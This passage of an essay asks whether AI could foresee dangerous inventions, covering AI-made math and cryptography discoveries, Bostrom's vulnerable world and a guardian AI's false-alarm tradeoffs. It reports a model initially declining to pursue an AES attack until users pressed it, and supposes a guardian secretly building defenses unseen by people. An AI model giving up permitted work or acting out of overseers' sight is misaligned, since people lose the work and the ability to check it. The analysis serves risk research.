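A cleaner solution is to train a model entirely on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one such model, TypewriterLM, and checks it for leakage by asking it about 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Knowledge of events after 1913 would mean that later text had got into the training data. It is easy to let such text in by mistake. Another model, Talkie, was supposed to be trained on nothing written after 1930, but Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* notes that it had learned that Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933.

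If researchers had a collection of text up to 1937 with no later material mixed in, they could train a model on it and ask whether uranium nuclei might split. This would test foresight better than anything so far, but the model would have far less to learn from than today's models, which owe much of their skill to the vast amount of recent text they were trained on. If it failed to predict fission, the model might simply be too weak, so the failure would not show that fission was unpredictable.

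### The findings nobody expected

Wu and colleagues did not sort the advances by how much they had surprised experts, so there is only indirect evidence about whether models do worse on the biggest surprises. In one sense, BrainBench's scoring method guarantees that they do, because it counts the abstract that is less surprising to the model as the model's answer. A model therefore gets a question wrong exactly when the real finding is more surprising to it than the false one.

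But the questions that were hard for models were only slightly more likely to be hard for neuroscientists, with a correlation of about 0.15, compared with about 0.75 between one model and another. A model could therefore predict some findings that would surprise an expert, and a person could catch some of the model's mistakes. A second model would catch fewer, because it would tend to make the same mistakes.

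On the painkiller question, GPT-5.4 predicted that the advance would not happen, because the claim was new and narrow and few such claims come true by a given date. This reasoning is right for most narrow claims, so a model that always uses it will be very accurate overall, but it will also reject nearly every breakthrough.

Sourati and Evans's model probably has a related weakness. It follows connections between scientists, and before 2012 few people worked on both gene editing and bacterial immunity, so it would have had few paths from one to the other. The information that improves its predictions of ordinary discoveries would have made it less likely to predict CRISPR gene editing.

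### Making the discovery first

An AI could also make a discovery before people do. The discovery would reveal the mechanism as well as the capability, and the AI could test whether it worked. It could also predict that people would later find the same thing, as Newton could have done with calculus.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about 9% of them. It fully solved 63% of the 372, or roughly 6% of all it attempted, and solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results came with complete computer-checked proofs. OpenAI withdrew three of the results within days.

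Most of the results took little effort. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, notes that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. Even people who worked with the model every day had not expected this. Two weeks earlier, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI acknowledged that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians.

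The answers were sometimes surprising too. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes how the model answered a question about quantum computing that he and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007. The answer was the opposite of what most experts expected. The model also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which many specialists had doubted. The conjecture implies that many optimization problems are hard even to solve approximately. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career trying to prove it, and wrote that the proof depends on "a completely new bizarre code", unlike those people had been using.

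In cryptography, the best-documented case involves HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that its designers hoped would withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate to become a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

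HAWK is based on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain hidden symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but did not know whether anybody could find one in HAWK's. Mythos found one, which reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times less. Larger versions were still impractical to break, but their keys would have had to double in size to be as secure as promised. HAWK's designers withdrew it, as Wetmore (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*.

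Anthropic says this kind of result is expected, since the review was meant to find weaknesses. SIKE, a candidate in an earlier round, had turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. Someone could therefore have predicted that reviewers would break some of the candidates, but could hardly have predicted, without doing the work, that they would break HAWK with this symmetry.

Mythos nearly missed a second discovery because it predicted that it would fail. When researchers asked for a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, it replied that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. Townes's colleagues had been similarly discouraging about the maser. After the researchers sent several messages urging it to keep looking for new ideas, Mythos found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous one. It produced the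 idea in days, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

### From stated problems to unstated ones

People had already stated every problem in these examples. Mathematicians had often spent decades deciding which questions were worth asking and making them precise. Aaronson describes the people most affected as those who cared about "crisply-stated problems". People also had to write the questions for First Proof, a challenge in February 2026. Its organizers ruled out leakage by using ten research problems whose solutions had never been online, and eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that OpenAI's model probably solved at least five.

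The distinction is not absolute, because solving a stated problem can require ideas that nobody has stated. No list of known codes included the one in the Unique Games proof. The mathematical model evidently found an unlisted method for solving a known problem, which GPT-5.4 seldom did when Wu and colleagues asked it to propose the approach that scientists would take. The difference is partly because the mathematical model was newer and stronger, and partly because a discoverer needs only one approach that works, while a forecaster has to name the one that other people will choose. A discoverer can also fail more than 90% of the time and still produce hundreds of results, as long as there is a reliable way to recognize the successes.

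A computer can check a mathematical proof. Attacks on ciphers can often be tested too. For example, the researchers could run the attack on HAWK and see whether it recovered the key. Marcus (2026) reasonably objects in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that OpenAI disclosed too little about its procedure for outsiders to tell whether it would work beyond mathematics. In other sciences, reasoning is often not enough, and someone has to do an experiment, as with fission.

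Solving mathematical problems also doesn't show an ability to notice harmful uses. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results he was asked about, though he expected some practical uses once people understood the ideas. The drug-discovery researchers had the skill to find poisons with their software long before they thought of trying.

An AI could make up for this by asking a huge number of questions. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of the October results took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If every attempt cost that much, examining all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 known techniques would cost between $50 million and $500 million, which a government or a large company could afford. Examining every group of three would cost at least $17 billion. The search would produce proofs in mathematics, but in biology or chemistry it would mostly produce a long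 list of untested hypotheses. Testing them would require some of the experiments that defenders would most want to prevent.

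## Could a guardian foresee which dangerous capabilities humans will invent next?

Nobody knows how many dangerous inventions people have yet to make, or whether any would be worse than nuclear weapons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones are moderately harmful or bring both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and they cannot uninvent a technology once it exists.

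Nick Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Suppose a person could instead cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. No government could remove all the glass, metal and batteries from its territory. If it banned nuclear physics without saying why, the dismissed physicists would try to work out the reason, and some would guess correctly. Before physicists discovered fission, nobody could say how hard a bomb would be to build.

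Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless they first change how the world is governed. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The present arrangement, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", has three features:

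- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global problems that require states to cooperate.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

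In the simplest version of Bostrom's urn, each ball's color is a complete surprise, so a guardian could do nothing in advance. Bostrom therefore suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their color. Strings could tie some balls together, since one invention can bring another with it, as CRISPR did with gene drives. The urn could also be a long tube, because some inventions have to come before others, and many hands could reach into it at once. These changes make the urn much more like the history of invention, and a guardian's chances of foreseeing a dangerous invention depend on how much it could learn from the textures.

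### Leaving the problem to superintelligence

Some people expect a sufficiently capable AI to deal with these dangers, but countering a danger that has already emerged is easier than predicting it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public arguments about AI risk, identifies five speakers who argued that advanced AI could find and neutralize threats such as engineered pathogens, and is therefore more likely to help keep humanity from destroying itself than to destroy it. Bostrom (2026) likewise writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that an aligned superintelligence could "counter new bioweapons or other emerging dangers".

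Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends developing AI systems that forecast new technologies and their strategic effects. It argues that even a small head start could matter if it allowed a protective technology to arrive before the danger it protects against. This aim is more modest than complete foresight, since foreseeing even some dangers helps a defender.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is more pessimistic about forecasting. It lists dangers such as swarms of tiny drones, then says that most of what is to come might be technologies nobody has imagined. In its thought experiment, a century of intellectual progress takes place between 1925 and 1935. Many of the major developments would have been "not even close to foreseeable", even for someone trying hard to predict them. That is plausible for a human forecaster in 1925, but it is weaker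 evidence about a guardian that could do much of the century's research itself.

The paper also considers the view that people should work only on aligning superintelligence and leave every other problem to it. One objection is that some dangers may arise before superintelligence exists. For example, a small group might use a weaker AI to seize power and then control any more capable AI that came later. A guardian can protect people only once it exists and they let it act.

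In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) also objects that any AI that understands the world deeply enough to be very useful will uncover dangerous truths, and that aligning one system does not stop other people from building or modifying another. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made a freely available model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. If Nielsen is right, a guardian would have to anticipate what people could invent with powerful AI of their own. With it, they might soon find what he calls "recipes for ruin" that would otherwise have taken centuries to discover or never been found.

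### Reasons to expect success

Many important inventions had several independent inventors, so there must have been several ways to reach them, or one way that many people could see. A guardian far more capable than those people would probably find at least one of these ways. It would have the best chance of foreseeing inventions that many people are working on, as is usually the case for weapons with an obvious military use.

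A guardian could also judge when a danger was getting close by watching for its preconditions, because most famous inventions since 1900 appeared within about a decade of becoming straightforward to build. For each danger it had thought of, it could record what was still missing and pay closer attention as the pieces arrived. In 2011, for example, CRISPR gene editing still lacked a demonstration that people could direct Cas9 to a place they chose. Nextgov reported that the White House plans to convene a group on AI and biology. This would be a limited human version of the same approach, since the group would follow advances in one area where the parts of a danger might come together.

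A guardian with access to laboratory records could also use unpublished evidence, such as the fogged photographic plates that preceded the discovery of X-rays or the signals from uranium fragments that physicists blamed on their electronics. If it saw the same odd result in several laboratories, it would have good reason to think the equipment was working, and could ask somebody to investigate.

A guardian could also start its search from the harm. A screwdriver has endless uses, but there are far fewer ways to kill millions of people. A weapon that does so has to spread by itself, release a great deal of energy, exist in enormous numbers, or work through something millions of people depend on. Like "camera-like eye", these categories leave out a lot of detail, but they narrow the search a lot.

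*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* works backward in this way to estimate how much space one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would take up. A drone in a box measuring 4 by 4 by 2 centimeters needs 32 cubic centimeters, so 8.2 billion of them need about 262,000 cubic meters. A large aircraft hangar, 180 meters long, 76 wide and 19 high, holds about 260,000 cubic meters. (The paper gives the box half its true volume, but its conclusion roughly holds.) Anyone can do this calculation before such a drone exists. It identifies the capability and much of the mechanism, but not when the drone will be invented.

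Finally, a guardian could predict what people would learn by discovering it first. AI systems have already made discoveries ahead of people in mathematics and cryptography, and a much more capable system could go further, particularly where a computer can check the answer.

### How it could still be surprised

Convergence helps least with discoveries that seem unimportant beforehand. A guardian that looks for many people working on the same problem will pay little attention to a subject that only one or two are studying. It could explore neglected subjects itself, but to choose among them it would need some idea of which ones might matter. In 2005 that would have meant picking three papers on bacterial immunity out of all the others in biology. A guardian with enough computing power might examine everything, but most of it would be harmless.

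Intelligence also can't fully replace missing data. The scientists who altered mousepox had already thought of the deadly outcome and judged it unlikely. A guardian might have made a better estimate from the earlier papers, but it would eventually have needed to know how that virus behaved in those mice. If the only way to find out is to make the virus, the guardian must either stay uncertain or create the danger.

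A guardian that looked only for weapons would also miss some dangerous inventions. Bostrom describes black balls that would do harm even if nobody used them maliciously. One is a weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whichever country strikes first, so even peaceful governments are afraid to wait. Another is a profitable process whose side effects are tolerable when a few people use it but ruinous when half the world does. To recognize either, a guardian would have to predict both what the invention could do and how people would respond to it.

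Faster research would shorten the warning time. Suppose that a dangerous invention usually appears ten years after its last precondition, at the pace of twentieth-century research. If AI makes research ten times faster, the same work takes one year. In Bostrom's worst case, a laboratory publishes a result, and within days a blogger explains how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. The guardian would have had to notice that use before publication, when perhaps only the laboratory knew of the result.

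It would be hard to know how good a guardian's foresight was, because hardly anyone has measured what share of inventions technology forecasts predicted. One possible test is to train an AI on text in chronological order, so that it learns from everything up to 2015, predicts 2016, then reads what happened before predicting 2017. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests this as a way to train forecasters, but says it might be difficult and ineffective. This test would give a long record on ordinary inventions, but very few examples of catastrophic ones.

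Another test would compare two lists. Suppose that two systems each name 100 dangers that reviewers later confirm, and that 80 are on both lists. If the systems worked independently:

- estimated total = 100 × 100 ÷ 80 = 125 dangers
- recall of each system = 100 ÷ 125 = 80%
- recall of both lists together = 120 ÷ 125 = 96%

The estimate is too optimistic if the systems have the same blind spots, because they will agree about the obvious dangers and both miss the rest. Language models tend to share one another's mistakes more than people's, so comparing a guardian's list with one drawn up separately by people would probably be a better test than comparing it with another AI's.

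### Ten thousand lines of research

Even a guardian with excellent foresight would raise many false alarms. Suppose that scientists are pursuing 10,000 lines of research, of which 10 will lead to a dangerous capability. The guardian flags 90% of the dangerous lines and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Then:

- correct flags = 90% of 10 = 9
- false flags = 5% of 9,990 ≈ 500
- precision = 9 ÷ 509 ≈ 1.8%

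For every dangerous line the guardian flags, it also flags about 55 harmless ones, and it will probably still miss at least one of the ten dangerous lines. With 90% recall and independent misses, its chance of catching all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. To have a 95% chance of catching them all, it would need 99.5% recall (the tenth root of 0.95).

A second review could help with either problem, but not both. The table assumes that a second reviewer is as good as the first and makes mistakes independently.

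| How the guardian decides | Dangerous lines caught, on average | False flags | Chance of missing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 9 | 500 | 35% |
| Flags a line only if both reviews do | 8.1 | 25 | 12% |
| Flags a line if either review does | 9.9 | 974 | 90% |

The strict rule flags about 33 lines, few enough for people to examine properly, but it misses nearly every danger. The lenient rule catches almost every danger but flags nearly a tenth of science for investigation.

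The result also depends on whether misses are independent. If all ten dangers use the same mechanism, the guardian may see all of them or miss them all. Its chance of missing none could then be as high as 90% with a single review, but it would otherwise miss all ten. An observer who saw a long run without a miss could not tell whether the guardian's misses were independent.

Good defenses make the guardian's forecasting problem much easier, because a missed danger does not always lead to a catastrophe. Suppose that other defenses stop nine out of ten missed dangers. Each dangerous line then has a 1% chance of causing a disaster (10% of 10%), and the chance of avoiding disaster altogether rises from 35% to 90%. To raise it to 95%, the guardian would need a recall of about 95%, instead of the 99.5% it would need without those defenses.

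Human reviewers have chosen the opposite of the lenient rule. In 2003 the National Academies named seven kinds of biological experiment that deserved a security review, such as those that make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible. In *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014), the sociologist Brian Rappert collected the results of screening by journals and funders. The American Society for Microbiology's journals gave three of 16,000 submitted manuscripts an additional biosecurity review. Nature's publisher identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions as having dual-use potential and rejected none of them for that reason.

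At those rates, reviewers would flag two to four of the 10,000 lines of research in the example, so they would miss at least six of the ten dangerous ones even if every flag were correct. However, the rates are for manuscripts, not whole lines of research, and the figure of ten is invented. The reviewers may also have flagged few manuscripts because few warranted it.

Rappert has other explanations. Many of the procedures relied on scientists to notice the danger in their own work, although professional bodies kept saying that scientists were largely unaware of such dangers. The guidelines required reviewers to weigh future benefits against future harms but included no method for doing so. Reviewers also learned little about how earlier reviews had turned out, so they had no good way to improve. A guardian could be more alert than a busy scientist and more consistent than a committee, but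 it would have the same trouble finding out whether its decisions had been right.

### What people do with a warning

A guardian that found a danger would face a version of Szilard's problem, because warning people would reveal that there is something to find, and usually roughly where. In Bostrom's story, few of Szilard's colleagues will listen if he asks them to stop publishing without explaining why, but explaining would spread the dangerous idea.

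The nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it. McPhee published the remark, and according to Nielsen it prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. In a 1999 memo, the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that he and his colleagues had become aware of biological weapons only because their enemies kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make. Withholding research can also reveal a weapons program. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

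People may also ignore a warning. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and that he spoke as an expert in explosives. A guardian would have a better record than most human advisers, but most of its warnings would still be false, and a danger that people prevented would look like another false alarm. After a few hundred apparent false alarms, officials would be tempted to shorten the guardian's list of dangers.

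Something like this happened at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 2025, when the government ordered it to find projects that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new harmful properties. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces the agency's account. Staff drew up a list, then removed the projects they judged not to meet the definition. The agency's principal deputy director called this inappropriate and ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

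The staff had tried to flag fewer harmless projects (precision), while their superior wanted to miss fewer dangerous ones (recall). Someone who feared a catastrophe could defend the superior's decision, but it had drawbacks. Treatment Action Group counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis grants, many of them for basic research meant to lead to new drugs and vaccines. It says a letter to the White House listed another 172 awards for possible suspension. 虎嗅网 reports that the pause also stopped some antibody projects not directly connected to pathogens. Treatment Action Group has an interest in the matter because it campaigns for tuberculosis research, but a pause delays useful work whether or not the group is right about the risks.

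The policy that followed in July 2026 moved further toward recall. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that earlier rules applied to a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new one considers what a project might lead to. A list misses whatever its compilers did not think of, so the change makes sense for anyone worried about surprises, but it also makes it harder to tell which work is forbidden. Researchers who get this wrong can lose federal life-science funding for five years, according to 虎嗅网, so they have good reason to avoid harmless work that resembles forbidden work. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy is intended to have a chilling effect on all research into infectious disease.

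Restrictions can also move research instead of ending it. After President George W. Bush limited federal funding for work on embryonic stem cells in 2001, California's voters approved $3 billion of state money for it in 2004. The 2026 policy addresses part of this problem by prohibiting high-risk work in countries that lack adequate oversight, according to NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. But a funding rule has little effect on a foreign government or a private company that pays for its own research. If the work moves somewhere more secretive, the guardian will find it harder to monitor.

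A guardian could avoid some of these problems by building a defense without telling anyone what it was for. People would then have to trust it completely, because they could not tell whether it was hiding a real danger, had made a mistake, or was not aligned at all.

### Doing without exact foresight

Defenders can get much of what they need without a full forecast of the capability, its mechanism, date, inventor and consequences. The table lists what they must know beforehand to use each of five approaches. Every approach also requires some idea of the consequences, because without it nobody could judge whether the protection was worth its cost.

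| Approach | What it needs to know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Watching inputs | Mechanism | Monitoring of purchases and laboratories |
| Watching people | Mechanism, by the time someone uses it | Loss of privacy, risk of tyranny |
| Broad defenses | General kind of capability | Money, and new fears among rivals |
| Restricting research | Mechanism, or the work leading to it | Lost benefits |
| Making the discovery first | Capability to search for | Hazardous knowledge |

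Watching inputs has the best record. The designs that Taylor's remark inspired have apparently never led to a bomb, and Nielsen thinks the reason may be that the nuclear material is so hard to get. A defender who controls that material does not need to know who will design a bomb or when. For biology, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of laboratories owning the machines. Watching inputs fails if the ingredients are already everywhere, as in the story of the glass and metal, or if the guardian is wrong about the mechanism and so watches the wrong supplies.

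If the ingredients are common, the remaining option is to watch people. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, with AI monitoring the recordings for suspicious activity. At $140 per person, this would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, or roughly 1% of world output. Watching only likely offenders would not be enough. He estimates that even halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization might reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%, since some of these weapons would need only one user.

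This approach does not require anyone to predict the invention or the inventor, but the system has to recognize preparations for an attack. It also has to exist before the danger appears, because building it would take years and there might be only days of warning. Bostrom suggests that governments could build it and leave it mostly switched off, though he accepts that it would still make oppression easier. He also warns that people would become more cautious and conventional, and that a world government that fell into the wrong hands might never let a better one replace it.

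A guardian might watch people less intrusively than human officials would. Forethought proposes AI monitors that check whether anyone is building a weapon without revealing anything else they see. That would protect people from curious officials, but not from whoever decides what the monitors report. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* accepts for the sake of argument that the urn contains an easily used black ball, but denies that universal surveillance by states would help. One reason for doubt is that states built nearly all of the most destructive weapons so far, and surveillance of their citizens would not have stopped them.

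Bostrom points out that a new technology may need special equipment and expertise for its first few years, so that only the staff of certain laboratories could misuse it. A guardian could screen those staff, which would be much less intrusive than watching everybody. But the guardian would have to forecast where the inventors are likely to work, and screening would help only until the technology became easy to use.

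Broad defenses need the least foresight. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends germ-killing ultraviolet light in buildings, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems that detect new pathogens. A good mask protects its wearer against many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has invented yet, so the guardian would not need to know which virus to expect. It would still have to predict the general kind of danger, because masks are no use against drones or broken encryption.

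Some defenses create new dangers. A missile defense that worked would let a nuclear-armed country attack without fearing retaliation, so its rivals might strike before the system was finished. A guardian that defended only one country could therefore start the war it was trying to prevent. It would avoid this by defending every country at once.

Restricting research requires a more exact forecast, because someone must decide which work to stop. Restriction is most attractive when people give up little by stopping, as with mirror bacteria. A guardian that flagged 500 harmless lines of research could not reasonably ask people to abandon them all. It might ask for small precautions on most, such as a check before publication, and for a halt only on the few where further investigation made the danger seem real.

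A guardian that made the discovery first would know the mechanism instead of having to forecast it. It could then design a specific defense, as engineers do when they find a software flaw before criminals do. It would need to start with a question, such as whether a particular cipher has a weakness. Keeping an important discovery secret might give defenders three to twelve years, or much less if rival AI systems were searching for the same thing. But the dangerous knowledge would exist, and somebody could steal it. If the discovery depended on experiments, a dangerous organism or device might exist too.

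A rough date helps the guardian decide what to do first, though none of the five approaches requires an exact one. Patching software takes weeks, while fitting buildings with ultraviolet lights would take years. Agreements between governments can take even longer. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, but several decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. If a danger requires that kind of agreement, the guardian would have to identify it decades ahead, when the forecast would be least reliable and governments would have the least reason to believe it.
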